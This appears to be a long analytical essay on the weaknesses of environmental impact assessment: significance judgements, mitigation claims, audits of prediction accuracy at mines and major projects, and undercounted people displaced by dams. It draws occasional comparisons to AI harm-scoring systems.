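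Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, make a related argument about averages. They had AI judges score 11 language models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts, then looked at each model's average and its worst 5 percent of answers. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Their main results don't clearly show this, because ranking the models by average gives almost the same order as ranking them by their worst answers, with only one neighbouring pair changing places. An average can hide very harmful answers in principle, but in these data it mostly didn't. The study also divides harm by type, such as bias or unreliability, rather than by who suffers it.

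How people use the scores may matter more than the theory behind them. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department says that developers and consultants there often score their options on several weighted criteria. The method is supposed to make the trade-offs visible and force people to think about them, but the department says that in practice the reasons often get "buried" and people decide by the final scores. If an AI system printed a total above its table, a busy official would probably also decide by the total and overlook the reasons.

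A table also has weaknesses. Whoever writes it still chooses the groups, and a reader who counts the red rows is adding again, with every group weighted equally. But readers can easily spot a duplicate row in a table, which they can't do from a total. One compromise, suggested by Battelle's red flags, is to use the total to compare designs but separately examine any group that would lose more than a set amount, whatever the total. The authority would still have to choose that amount, and do so before seeing the scores.

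## What reviews of published assessments found

Consultants who write environmental impact statements rarely set such a cut-off in advance. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from seven countries. In every one, the writers relied on professional judgement to determine the significance of most or all of the harms.

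The statements came from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The researchers took the ten most recent from each place, except for Queensland, where they used 11, and New Zealand, where only seven were available. Nine people counted the predicted impacts, the promised mitigation measures and the impacts that the consultants called significant. They kept the consultants' classification of each impact. For items that needed interpretation, such as whether a promise was too vague to mean anything, they used fixed categories, practised together on a trial statement and met weekly to compare results.

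This kind of review can show which topics are missing and which claims lack evidence, but not whether a claim is true. For example, an engineering firm working for a proposed gas terminal in British Columbia reported that salmon did not use the eelgrass on nearby Flora Bank as a nursery. Jim Pojar, a former government ecologist, told The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, that the report was flawed and that in one case the surveyors had missed a fish population because they looked at the wrong time of year. A reviewer who only checked whether the firm had done a survey would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer also can't tell from the text whether its author was careless, short of time or trying to please the client.

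The number of predicted impacts varied a lot from place to place, but few were significant anywhere. The median statement listed two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative impacts, which build up from several projects. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers may drop or redesign the worst projects before anyone writes a statement, or that the methods may make significant harm hard to find. The counts fit both explanations, so the researchers looked at the methods.

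### Where and when the assessment stops

Mines provided the clearest test of time limits. When a mine exposes certain rocks to air and water, they produce acid that can run into streams even after the mine has closed. Nine of the statements covered mines with this risk. Most assessed impacts for no more than four years after closure, although published measurements show that the acid can last for decades or centuries. Only one, for a mine in British Columbia, covered a period long enough to match those measurements.

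All nine mines had plans to prevent or treat the acid, for example by adding lime or capping the rock, so the consultants may have expected little to escape. But Singh and colleagues cite reviews showing that such treatment tends to fail without upkeep and monitoring, which would have to continue long after year four. Nine mines are a small sample, and the researchers chose acid drainage because it is known to last, so the result doesn't show that other kinds of assessment stop too early.

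The evidence that assessments cover too little area is weaker. A 2018 preprint of the same paper, by Singh, Lerner and colleagues, concluded that the assessments consistently covered too little area as well as too little time, but the published version drops the claim about area. Many consultants named a species without saying which population they had studied, so the researchers couldn't work out how large the study area should have been. In every jurisdiction, they found statements whose study areas ignored where the animals live, but they couldn't say how common this was.

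### Harms that several projects cause together

Suppose a dam warms a river and a paper mill downstream lowers its oxygen. Fish that could survive either change might die from the two together. Ecologists call this a synergistic effect, because the combined harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms. In an antagonistic effect the combined harm is smaller than the sum, and in an additive one it equals the sum.

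| How the statement treated cumulative impacts | Share of the 68 statements |
|---|---|
| Considered synergistic or antagonistic effects | 4% |
| Considered additive effects only | 15% |
| Described a method but did not mention how impacts interact | 53% |
| Gave results without describing a method | 28% |

Consultants who described a method mostly checked whether the areas disturbed by different projects overlapped on a map. Only 3 percent of statements traced how the projects would together affect the same animals or places, for example through underwater noise from tankers serving several energy projects. None proposed extra mitigation for cumulative impacts. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be because a developer can act only on land it controls.

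The law often gives developers little reason to look further. A 2020 official review of Australia's main environmental law, quoted in The Conversation, found that "cumulative impacts on the environment are not systematically considered". Small losses can then add up without any one project reaching the threshold for significant impact. Natalya Maitz and colleagues at the University of Queensland (2023) studied the habitat that developers proposed to clear in Queensland and New South Wales. For the tiger quoll, a spotted marsupial predator, 82 percent of that habitat was in projects that screening had judged unlikely to have a significant impact.

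SafetyAnalyst, the system that adds up harms from chatbot requests, has both of these gaps. Its formula sums separate effects, which assumes that they don't interact. It also scores each request without counting the others, so a thousand answers that each do a little harm to the same people would all get low scores.

### Mitigation that works on paper

In 19 percent of the statements, the consultants rated significance both before and after mitigation. They listed 447 impacts that were significant at first and had some mitigation attached. After mitigation, they rated 425 of these, or 95 percent, as insignificant and the other 22 as still significant.

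That isn't suspicious in itself, because mitigation is supposed to reduce harm and developers have good reason to promise enough of it to bring harms below the threshold for significance. But there was little evidence that the measures would work. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how effective its measures would be and how uncertain that was. The consultants also left out research showing that some common measures can fail, such as building new fish habitat to replace what a project destroys. If one in five of the measures behind those 425 downgrades failed, 85 significant harms would be missing from the final lists.

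In a typical statement, roughly 5 to 11 percent of the measures used phrases such as "where feasible" or "to the extent possible", which made it unclear what the developer would do. Gerald Singh, the lead researcher, told The Narwhal that his group calls these "weasel words" because a company can promise to act if feasible and later say that it wasn't. Regulators often demand more detail when they issue a permit, so a vague promise may become firm later, but the public has to comment on the vague version.

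Many consultants rate only the harm that would remain after mitigation. In *Thresholds and criteria for evaluating and communicating impact significance in environmental statements*, Wood (2008) examined 30 British statements and found this in 37 percent of the landscape chapters and 27 percent of the noise chapters. If the consultants assume that a row of trees will hide a factory and the trees die, the reader has no rating for the view that the neighbours actually get. An AI system that took its harm scores from such a chapter would score the view as if the trees had already grown.

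### How a value judgement can pass as a technical finding

Jones and Morrison-Saunders explain in *Making sense of significance in environmental impact assessment* (2016) that significance combines the characteristics of an impact, such as its size, with its importance. Assessors using the Leopold matrix score the two separately so that readers can see where the assessors have applied their own values. In impact statements, consultants often report both together as "not significant". This sounds like a measurement because it appears under an expert's name in a document full of measurements, and because scientists also use "significant" in a purely statistical sense.

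Readers could separate the two parts if consultants explained their reasoning, but 69 percent of the statements that Singh and colleagues read did not clearly describe how the consultants had defined significance. In about half of the statements, the consultants used numerical thresholds for some impacts, often without saying why they had chosen those numbers. The sample included no statements from Asia or Africa, but *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a review of Indian reports, also found that the significance stage was the weakest.

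The people affected had little part in these judgements. Stakeholders directly shaped the findings on significance in only five statements, all from New Zealand. Teams of Māori identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the impacts on them. Elsewhere, consultants usually recorded people's concerns or answered them at meetings, and sometimes only gave out information. They consulted business groups in 88 percent of cases and community organisations in 51 percent. Singh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the missing groups had been ignored, had lacked the resources to take part or had no stake in the project.

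Thresholds can hide value judgements too. One of the British statements that Wood reviewed was for a bypass road near Crewe. The consultants predicted that traffic noise would rise by as much as 6 decibels, to 62.2, about the increase that quadrupling the traffic would cause. They judged this "not to be significant" and proposed no specific mitigation, because 62.2 was below a threshold of 68. That threshold came from guidelines on when a home qualifies for a government noise insulation grant, and people may mind noise well below that level.

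Consultants on another project used the same 68-decibel threshold but also counted any rise of more than 3 decibels as significant. By that rule, the same predicted noise from the Crewe road would have been a significant impact. Under the scales in three other statements, it would have been a "moderate" one.

### Harms above the threshold

In *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Clarke Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed ten recent assessments from British Columbia. Consultants had used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10 percent of the things they assessed. Jackie Lerner, one of the researchers, said in a University of British Columbia interview, *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, that the thresholds covered matters such as air quality, water quality and human health. Whenever consultants predicted that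 a project would exceed a threshold, they still concluded that the effect was not significant, unlike the Crewe consultants, who applied the threshold they had chosen.

They gave several kinds of reason, sometimes in combination. Applied to a dam, these would be:

- **A larger area.** The dam harms the fish in one river, but the province has plenty of fish.
- **A longer period.** The water will be too muddy for three years, which is short compared with the life of the dam.
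- **Existing damage.** The river already exceeds the pollution limit, so a little more makes no difference.
- **Uncertainty.** The model may have overestimated the harm, so the river may stay within the limit.
- **A looser threshold.** The dam breaks the usual limit but would meet a less strict one used somewhere else.

To illustrate the first of these with invented numbers, suppose 2,000 salmon spawn in the river, the dam would kill 600 of them, and the accepted threshold is a loss of 10 percent. The river would lose 30 percent of its salmon, three times the threshold. But the consultant divides the 600 by the province's 200,000 salmon instead and gets a loss of 0.3 percent, far below the threshold.

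Both percentages are correct. The 0.3 percent figure is the right one for judging whether salmon will survive in the province, but 30 percent is the right one for judging whether the villages along the river will have enough to eat, because the villagers can't fish in a river hundreds of kilometres away. Choosing the province therefore means deciding not to count the villagers' losses separately, although the consultant seems only to have chosen a study area. The choice also hides cumulative harm. Ten such dams on ten such rivers would each take 0.3 percent of the province's salmon, or 3 percent in total, while ten sets of villages would each lose 30 percent of their fish.

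The other reasons have similar weaknesses. A model that may overestimate harm may also underestimate it, so uncertainty alone is no reason to expect less harm. Singh told The Narwhal that the argument from existing damage was "scorched earth reasoning", because a polluted river can still get worse and people may want to clean it up. Any of these reasons could be sound for a particular project, but the pattern is suspicious because the consultants reached the same verdict every time. However, this evidence comes from ten assessments in one province, and the seven-country review does not independently confirm it because most of the same researchers worked on both studies.

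Hegmann (2019) criticised the British Columbia study, objecting that the researchers defamed practitioners, wanted assessment to be a scientific exercise, ignored the work's complexity and overlooked the regulators' own review. The researchers replied that they were criticising an institutional conflict of interest rather than accusing consultants of corruption, and that complexity and uncertainty could not explain why every case went the same way. They also compared the developers' reports with the regulators' decisions and found that the conclusions on significance matched 93 to 95 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that regulators depend heavily on the reports. The conclusions would also match this often if most of them were uncontroversial and correct, so the figure doesn't show how closely regulators checked the disputed ones.

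### The case for judgement in the open

Rating the significance of an impact always requires judgement, because somebody has to decide what matters. Wilkins (2003), in *The need for subjectivity in EIA*, goes further and treats subjectivity as a strength. Wilkins sees an assessment as partly a forum where the public, developers and regulators discuss what should be built, and where people's values belong. Wood takes a similar position but asks how well the consultants support their judgements.

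Wood describes a study of a wind farm in which residents who favoured wind power rated the farm's effect on the view as more severe, but also more acceptable, than indifferent residents did. They could separate how large the change was from whether they would accept it, which a consultant's single rating usually fails to do. The study didn't bear out a common worry about involving the public, that people will call every effect of a project they dislike significant and every effect of one they like trivial.

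Publishing the criteria helps only if the consultant used them. Wood warns that some consultants may print a grid of definitions to look systematic and then decide by other means, or define "substantial" so strictly that no impact ever qualifies. Similarly, the explanation a language model writes next to its harm score may not describe how the model arrived at the score. SafetyAnalyst partly avoids this problem because it calculates the verdict with its published weights. But the model still decides whether to label a harm "Minor" or "Significant" before the formula is applied, and the weights don't help a reader check that decision.

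## How often the predictions came true

Unlike a label such as "Minor", a forecast that villages below a dam will lose 30 percent of their fish can be checked against events by recording the catch, but few people go back and do this. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, knows of only a handful of studies on the accuracy of impact predictions and calls their results mixed. It says that assessors rarely miss an impact but often overestimate or underestimate its size.

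The share of predictions counted as accurate in an ex-post audit depends on how close to the actual outcome researchers require a prediction to be, and on how they treat predictions that nobody can test.

### Audits in three countries

An American audit from 1987 covered 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 impact statements. It found few forecasts that were clearly wrong, and even fewer impacts that nobody had forecast. But only 30 percent of the impacts came close to their forecasts without any qualification. Almost as many passed mainly because the forecast was vague. A forecast that a dam "may affect fishing to some extent", for example, would hardly ever be wrong. Including the vague forecasts raises the accuracy rate from 30 percent to nearly 60 percent.

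*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) checked 865 predictions from 28 projects in Britain through site visits, interviews and documents. The researchers could test 488 of the predictions and rated each of those as accurate, nearly accurate or inaccurate.

| Result | Predictions | Share of the 488 testable | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|---|
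| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 79% | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 21% | 12% |
| Not testable | 377 | (none) | 44% |

The same 383 successes make up 79 percent of the testable predictions but only 44 percent of all predictions:

(488 ÷ 865) × (383 ÷ 488) = 383 ÷ 865 = 44 percent

The true accuracy lies between 44 percent, if every untestable prediction was wrong, and 88 percent, if every one was right. The 79 percent figure is a fair estimate only if the untestable predictions were about as accurate as the others. Wood and colleagues could not test them mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the result depended on timing. Missing data may be unrelated to a prediction's accuracy, but vague wording is probably related to it, since a consultant who is unsure has a good reason to be vague.

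Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian projects also arrived at 44 percent, but this was the average accuracy of the predictions, whereas the British figure is the share of all predictions that passed a test. Buckley used only quantified, testable predictions, gave each a percentage for how close it came to the actual result, and averaged the percentages. One way to calculate such a percentage is to divide the smaller of the predicted and actual amounts by the larger, so a prediction of 44 tonnes of dust is 44 percent accurate if the project produces 100. An average of 44 percent could come from predictions that all missed by a wide margin, or from a mix of very accurate and very inaccurate ones. We therefore can't tell from the two figures whether British or Australian consultants did better.

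Buckley also found that consultants' predictions tended to be further off when they underestimated harm, which is the more dangerous error. Accuracy averaged 33 percent where the impact was worse than predicted and 53 percent where it was not. If accuracy means the smaller figure divided by the larger, a prediction scores 33 percent when the harm is three times as large as forecast. The overall average was 44 percent, so about 45 percent of the impacts must have been worse than predicted (0.45 × 33 + 0.55 × 53 = 44).

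Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that the statements had not predicted, which fits the American result and EIANZ's summary. This gives some reassurance that statements cover the relevant topics, but less that they include everyone affected.

### Clean water at metal mines

Few audits separate the prediction of a harm from the prediction that mitigation will prevent it. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) does this for metal mines in the United States. Earthworks, a nonprofit that campaigns against damage from mining, sponsored and published the study, so it had an interest in finding failures. But the researchers sent drafts to federal regulators and industry consultants for comment, and they took their evidence largely from impact statements and government water records.

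The researchers identified 183 major mines that had operated since 1975, obtained impact documents for 71 of them and chose 25 to study closely, partly because their water data were easy to get. Nearly all the documents predicted that water would meet legal standards once mitigation was in place. The researchers then checked whether mining had caused the water to fail those standards.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
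|---|---|---|
| Mines that broke a standard because of mining | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, mines that had forecast a low impact without mitigation | 4 | 2 |
| Of these, mines that had forecast a low impact with mitigation | 11 | 10 |

Of the 25 mines, 19 broke a standard for one kind of water or both. At most of them, the consultants had seen a risk of pollution but expected mitigation to control it. Kuipers and colleagues found failed or inadequate mitigation at 16 mines, including nine where a liner leaked, an embankment failed or mine waste spilled. At 11 mines, the original study of the rock was inadequate, for example because the samples didn't represent the rock the company later dug up. These results are a reason to distrust the downgrades in the seven-country review, where consultants rated 95 percent of significant impacts as insignificant after mitigation.

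Kuipers and colleagues conclude that the forecasts that didn't account for mitigation were more accurate. The table only partly supports this, because it leaves out the mines that stayed within the standards. A consultant who predicted pollution everywhere would be right about all 15 mines that polluted surface water and wrong about all the clean ones. Seven mines had kept their surface water within the standards, so their optimistic forecasts had been right so far, although three of the seven are in the California desert.

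The researchers also looked for warning signs. Thirteen mines were close to surface water and had rock with a moderate or high potential to produce acid or release contaminants. Eleven of these broke surface water standards, and ten of those eleven had been forecast to meet them. A regulator could use a pattern like this to question a new forecast. However, the researchers rated each mine by the highest risk given in any of its statements, including those written after problems had appeared, so the signs may have been less clear before digging began.

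Forecasts can look too optimistic because auditors see only the mines that were approved. With few exceptions, an agency could not approve a mine whose impact statement predicted unacceptable water quality. Suppose that 100 proposed mines would each pollute at exactly the legal limit, and that honest consultants underestimate the pollution as often as they overestimate it. The agency approves only the 50 mines with low estimates, so an auditor who later visits them will find that every forecast was too low. Some errors at real mines may have arisen this way, but the audit can't separate them from errors caused by pressure from clients, which a later section examines.

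### Jobs, taxes and passengers

Authorities usually approve mines because they expect jobs and tax revenue, so errors in forecasting those benefits matter as much as errors in forecasting harm. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecast and actual benefits of three British Columbia coal mines from 1999 to 2019, all in the critical habitat of endangered caribou. The mines provided 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast tax revenue. If habitat loss matched the forecast, the province gave up about 1.7 times as much habitat per job as officials had expected. The province's mining association called the information "outdated" and said the results misrepresented mines and their economic effects (CTV News, *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*).

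*Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) extends the comparison to 27 mines of many kinds, which won approval in the province from 1995 onwards and were due to open by 2022. On average, output was 77 percent below forecast, employment 88 percent below and tax revenue almost 100 percent below. (The abstract gives 82 percent for employment, but the figures for individual mines average 88.)

Those averages are so low mainly because 13 of the mines have never operated. A mine that never opens employs no miners, but it also does much less damage than forecast. The mines that did open are therefore a better guide to whether people suffered the harm without getting the benefit. Eleven of them had adequate production records and produced about half the forecast amount. Only four had adequate employment records, and they provided about half the forecast jobs. Results varied a lot among these mines. Kemess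 South produced slightly more than forecast, and Mount Milligan employed 11 percent more people than forecast.

The researchers compared forecasts with results only for the years in which a mine was scheduled to operate. A mine that opened late therefore scored zero for the years of delay and got no credit for jobs it provided after its planned closing date. This fairly tests whether the benefits came when promised, but it can understate the total.

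Missing records also limited the audit to 55 of the 81 possible comparisons (27 mines, with three kinds of benefit each). Mining companies in the province don't have to report how many people each mine employs. Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025) write in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* that no government agency or ministry systematically checks how much of the promised benefit arrives. Collard worked on all three of these studies, so they are not independent.

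Other industries have also had shortfalls, though mostly smaller ones. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, studied 2,062 public investments and measured benefits by first-year use. Use averaged 66 percent of the forecast for rail, 89 percent for dams and 96 percent for roads. Across the project types, construction costs were 43 percent above forecast and first-year benefits 17 percent below, as weighted averages. Together, these figures would reduce the ratio of benefits to costs to 58 percent of what planners expected (0.83 ÷ 1.43). But only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits, so this calculation mostly combines the costs of some projects with the benefits of others.

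Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, accepts that the errors are large but denies that they show the projects made society worse off. Use may grow after the first year, and a project can fall short of its forecast and still be worth building. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $20 million a year for 25 years. With the average errors, it costs $143 million and brings $16.6 million a year. If benefits lose 4 percent of their value for each year people wait for them, they are worth about $259 million today, far more than the cost. But if the planners had expected only $8 million a year, the same errors would turn a forecast gain of $25 million into a loss of $39 million.

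In Välilä's simulations of an average project, 87.5 percent of the results were positive. That share depends on assuming that planners expect first-year benefits of 10 to 50 percent of construction costs, and Välilä acknowledges that major projects may fall below 10 percent. Välilä works for the European Investment Bank, which finances infrastructure, but writes in a personal capacity. The simulations don't change the main point, because Flyvbjerg and Bester measured forecast errors rather than the total value of the projects. Such errors are most likely to reverse a decision when expected benefits barely exceed costs, or when an AI system's total is barely on the acceptable side of zero.

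### Predictions about people

Audits of social predictions are rarer. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England, the developer paid for monitoring throughout eight years of construction. *Auditing the Socio-economic Impacts of a Major Construction Project* (Chadwick and Glasson, 1999) used the results to check predictions about traffic and the local economy that the developer had presented at a public inquiry.

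Glasson and a team from Oxford Brookes University later audited Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, for a group of local councils. They counted a numerical prediction as accurate if the result came within about 10 percent of it. In the first two and a half years of building, the size of the workforce and the share of local recruits were close to the predictions. More than 90 percent of workers used the park-and-ride buses that the developer had promised. But some workers parked in nearby villages, a problem the team described as unexpected. Workers from outside the area also rented more private homes than predicted and were more concentrated in the town of Bridgwater.

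The housing result is hard to interpret because most of the predictions were for the peak of construction, years later. The team could not test the predictions about environmental health and nature because too little monitoring data was public. A second study in 2024, around the peak of construction, still found little public data on the environment.

Glasson's team reported results by topic, and the overall figures from the British, American and Australian audits pool predictions about many different effects, so none of them shows whether forecasts were less accurate for some affected groups than for others. There is a hint of this at Hinkley, where the developer decides how many workers to hire and can run buses for them but has less control over where they rent homes. Its forecasts may therefore be better for workers than for local tenants. One building site isn't enough to establish that,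 and Hinkley is a favourable case because somebody paid for monitoring. Miscounts of the people displaced by dams, covered in the next section, can be much more serious.

### Obstacles to testing a prediction

The simplest obstacle to checking predictions is vague wording. A prediction of "some reduction in fish stocks" is correct whether stocks fall by 2 percent or 80 percent. A prediction without a date is almost as hard to refute, because the effect could still happen later.

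Projects also change after the assessment. If the company builds a lower dam than the one assessed, an auditor who finds less flooding than predicted learns little about the consultant's skill. At Hinkley, main construction began years after approval, and by then some of the information about the area was out of date. The developer also later raised its estimate of the peak workforce.

A missing baseline can make a bad forecast look perfect. Suppose a consultant predicts that a dam will reduce the catch by 30 percent, and the catch falls from 100 tonnes to 70. If the catch in similar rivers without dams fell to 85 tonnes over the same years, the dam probably caused only about half of the decline, so the consultant predicted about twice the real effect. Kuipers and colleagues had this problem at mines. They found 16 where contamination in groundwater exceeded drinking water standards, but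 counted only 13 because the contamination at the other three may have been there before mining.

Someone also has to collect the data and make it public. Kuipers and colleagues spent about 16 months obtaining impact documents from agencies and libraries because no single archive held them. European law has required some monitoring of projects since a 2014 directive took effect, but in many places developers don't have to monitor theirs. They also have little reason to do so voluntarily, since the results could embarrass them and may be of no use to a developer that never builds another dam.

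Successful mitigation can also make a correct warning look false. Suppose a consultant warns that a dam will cut the catch by 30 percent, so the company builds a fish ladder and the catch falls by only 5 percent. The warning may have been right about a dam without a ladder, but nobody can observe what the catch would have been in that case. An auditor who marks the warning as wrong would penalise the consultant for a useful warning. The solution is to record one forecast with mitigation and one without, as many of the mine statements did. An auditor can test the forecast with mitigation directly, but the other remains uncertain unless the mitigation fails or a similar project goes ahead without it.

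The same problem is worse for SafetyAnalyst. When a chatbot refuses a request because of the system's prediction, it gives no answer, so no one can measure the effects that answer would have had.

### Follow-up programmes

The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Guidance for implementing the impact assessment follow-up international best practice principles* describes a follow-up programme as a set of objectives and activities rather than a single measurement. These programmes usually include monitoring, audits, acting on problems and informing the public.

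Glasson's team recommended setting three levels for each effect in advance. For traffic through a village, for example, 400 lorries a day might be an early warning, at 500 the developer might have to act, and 600 might trigger a response that the developer and the council had already agreed. With the levels already set, nobody has to argue about whether the harm is significant after it has started.

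A programme of this kind can protect people without testing the predictions. *Review of validity of EIA predictions and recommendations*, from a monitoring report on a Hong Kong project, says that some measurements exceeded the permitted levels but attributes none of these to the project. It concludes that the project complied with all standards, and that this compliance "reflected that the EIA predictions were found accurate". But compliance doesn't show that predictions were accurate. If a consultant predicts 60 decibels of noise, the limit is 75 and the actual level is 74, the project complies but the prediction is badly wrong. The finding of compliance also depended on a judgement that other sources had caused every breach, which readers can't check without the measurements and the reasons.

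Some evidence suggests that follow-up changes what developers do. After the first Hinkley audit, the developer began a major review of its plans, including those for workers' housing, and work began on a group to monitor the environment. The 2024 study found that good data were still coming in on many effects but that progress on some of the earlier recommendations was mixed. Neither study compared Hinkley with a similar site that had no follow-up, so they can't show how much harm the programme prevented. The monitoring worked best for transport, health and community safety, where established groups published regular figures, and less well for housing, where the data were scattered.

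### What a harm score needs before anyone can audit it

If an AI system rates a dam's harm to "fishing communities" as 7 out of 10, catch records can't show whether the rating was right, because the score doesn't correspond to any particular outcome. The system has to add four things to make the score testable.

To check a prediction, an auditor needs it to name a group that a surveyor could find, such as the 120 households that fish from three particular villages. Otherwise, the auditor might measure the average for the whole district and miss a collapse in one village's catch. The prediction also needs a measurable quantity, such as a fall of at least 20 percent in the weight of fish those households catch in a year, compared with similar villages on a river without a dam. Finally, it needs a date, perhaps the fifth year after the reservoir fills.

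The fourth is a probability. Even a good forecaster can't be certain about the fish, and a flat prediction would hide how uncertain it was. EIANZ notes that impact reports tend to do this, partly because their authors want to appear confident. The full forecast might then read:

> If the planned fish ladder works, there is a 70 percent chance that in the fifth year after the reservoir fills, the 120 fishing households in the three villages will catch at least 20 percent less fish by weight than they would have without the dam, judging by similar villages on an undammed river.

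The forecast specifies the mitigation, a fish ladder, so that the auditor knows which version of the dam it describes. A second forecast could give the probability without the ladder.

One result can't show that a 70 percent forecast was wrong, since the harm should fail to happen three times in ten. An auditor needs many forecasts and a way to score them together. A common method is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s:

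Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the harm happened at seven of ten similar dams. A forecaster who always said 70 percent scores 0.21, one who always said 50 percent scores 0.25, one who was always certain of harm scores 0.30, and one who always gave a reassuring 10 percent scores 0.57. The dams should be on different rivers, because ten villages below the same dam are likely to do well or badly together and so provide much less evidence than ten separate tests.

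SafetyAnalyst provides some of what an auditor would need. It names stakeholders, though often groups as broad as "businesses and organizations". Its likelihood labels correspond to ranges of probability, so more than 70 percent of the effects it labels High should happen. But its extent labels don't specify a quantity, and "downstream" doesn't specify a date, so an auditor couldn't tell which effects had happened. An AI company could ask a model to include specific groups, quantities and dates in its forecasts at little extra cost, but somebody would still have to survey the affected households five years later. A later section discusses whether those forecasts would be accurate.

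Even the fuller form doesn't help much with rare disasters. If each of ten dams has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, there is a 90 percent chance that none will. If the true risk is 5 percent, that chance is still 60 percent. An auditor who finds all ten dams standing learns very little about which estimate was right. The auditor has to combine records from hundreds of dams or test the parts of the forecast that can fail more often, such as whether the spillway gates open when the operators need them.

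## Which affected groups were left out

Planners of large dams have regularly undercounted the people their projects would affect. Much of the evidence comes from the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000), which covers, in varying depth, about 1,000 of the world's roughly 45,000 large dams. The commission grew out of a 1997 workshop held by the World Bank and IUCN, a conservation body. Its members included the head of ABB, an engineering company that supplied dam equipment, and Medha Patkar, who led the campaign against India's Sardar Sarovar dam.

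In each of the commission's detailed case studies, the planners' first assessment missed between 2,000 and 40,000 affected people. A broader survey found that developers had resettled 35 percent more people than planned. The commission considers that figure a minimum because campaigners disputed many of the official figures.

The World Bank had also been unsure how many people its projects were moving. In 1992 it began a review, *Resettlement and development*, which covered every project in its 1986 to 1993 portfolio that involved resettlement. According to the World Commission on Dams, Bank-funded projects had to resettle 47 percent more people than the Bank had estimated when it appraised the projects.

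If these errors were random, the overestimates would roughly cancel the underestimates. Part of the gap may simply come from families growing while a project waits for money. But the 47 percent includes only people who were eventually counted, and often nobody did a count. River Resource Hub's *Dammed, Displaced and Forgotten*, a campaigners' article that cites an audit of the Bank, says that in 2009 the Bank had figures for only 204 of its 747 active projects with resettlement.

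### The count at Sardar Sarovar

The Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada River shows how a count of affected people can grow. The figures in the table come from the World Commission on Dams. Patkar's role gives readers a reason to check them, but officials, not campaigners, made the estimates.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Families to be displaced | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tribunal on the states' dispute over the river | 6,147 | 39,700 |
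| 1987 | World Bank mission | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 1991 | Project authorities | 27,000 | (not given) |
| About 2000 | Three state governments | 41,000 | 205,000 |

Population growth explains only a small part of the increase. At 2 percent a year, roughly India's rate at the time, 39,700 people would have become about 60,000 by 2000.

Even the last estimate left out at least 157,000 people displaced by the canals, who would bring the total to 362,000, nine times the 1979 figure. It also left out people who lost land to a new wildlife sanctuary, people who had to make room for those the dam displaced, and 900 families who had moved in the early 1960s to clear the construction site. Nobody had assessed the effects on livelihoods downstream.

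Most of these people became known through protest rather than the official assessment. When the World Bank agreed a loan in 1985, India had not finished its own environmental review, according to *An Overview of Revisions to the World Bank Resettlement Policy*. Villagers began organising against the dam that year, and the authorities started serious surveys only in response, several years after construction had begun.

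The campaign also led the Bank to commission an independent review. Bradford Morse, a former US congressman, chaired it, and Thomas Berger, the judge from the Mackenzie Valley inquiry, was his deputy. According to AlterNet's *Damming the World Bank* (2005), the review was so critical that the Bank withdrew with $170 million of its $450 million loan not yet paid out, the first time in almost fifty years that it had left a project unfinished. India kept building without the Bank. By 2000 the authorities had resettled fewer than 20 percent of the displaced people they recognised, so a better count had not yet helped most of them much.

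Assessments leave out affected groups in four main ways. The assessor may set the boundary of the study too narrowly, or use a legal definition of "affected" that excludes people. An average for a large group may hide the losses of a smaller group within it. And some of those affected, such as future people and animals, can't speak for themselves.

### Boundaries drawn too tightly

Counting the homes inside a planned reservoir is the easiest way to estimate how many people a dam will affect, but it misses people in the path of the canals, as at Sardar Sarovar, and anyone affected by a later stage of the project. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reported that two dams of the Upper Krishna project in India were displacing about 240,000 people. That figure excluded another 150,000 to 200,000 who would have to leave when the builders raised one dam to its final height, because the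 Bank wasn't financing that stage.

Counting only the people inside the reservoir's outline also leaves out those who keep their homes but lose their livelihoods. When construction of Thailand's Pak Mun dam began in 1991, officials had counted 241 families as displaced. Another 1,459 households later had to move, bringing the total to 1,700, the figure given in a World Bank list of projects. The dam also blocked fish migrating from the Mekong. After long protests, the government admitted that people had lost fishing income, and by March 2000 it had paid interim compensation to 6,204 households, about 26 times the first count.

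Dams can cause losses far downstream. The Manantali dam on the Senegal River deprived between 500,000 and 800,000 people of access to productive floodplains, according to the World Commission on Dams. These people had relied on the yearly flood to water their crops and pasture. In Colombia, the Urrá 1 dam displaced 12,000 people and severely affected more than 60,000 fishermen downstream.

In *Lost in Development's Shadow*, Richter, Postel and colleagues (2010) made the first global estimate of people living downstream of large dams. Their figure was 472 million people who depend on rivers the dams have altered, compared with the commission's estimate of 40 to 80 million displaced. Richter and colleagues call the 472 million "potentially affected" because the estimate is based on where people live, not on what each of them lost. River Resource Hub's *The Forgotten Downstream Victims of Large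 Dams* used this estimate to claim that dams had probably harmed at least that many. Even if only one in ten lost something important, that would be 47 million people, about as many as the lower estimates of displacement.

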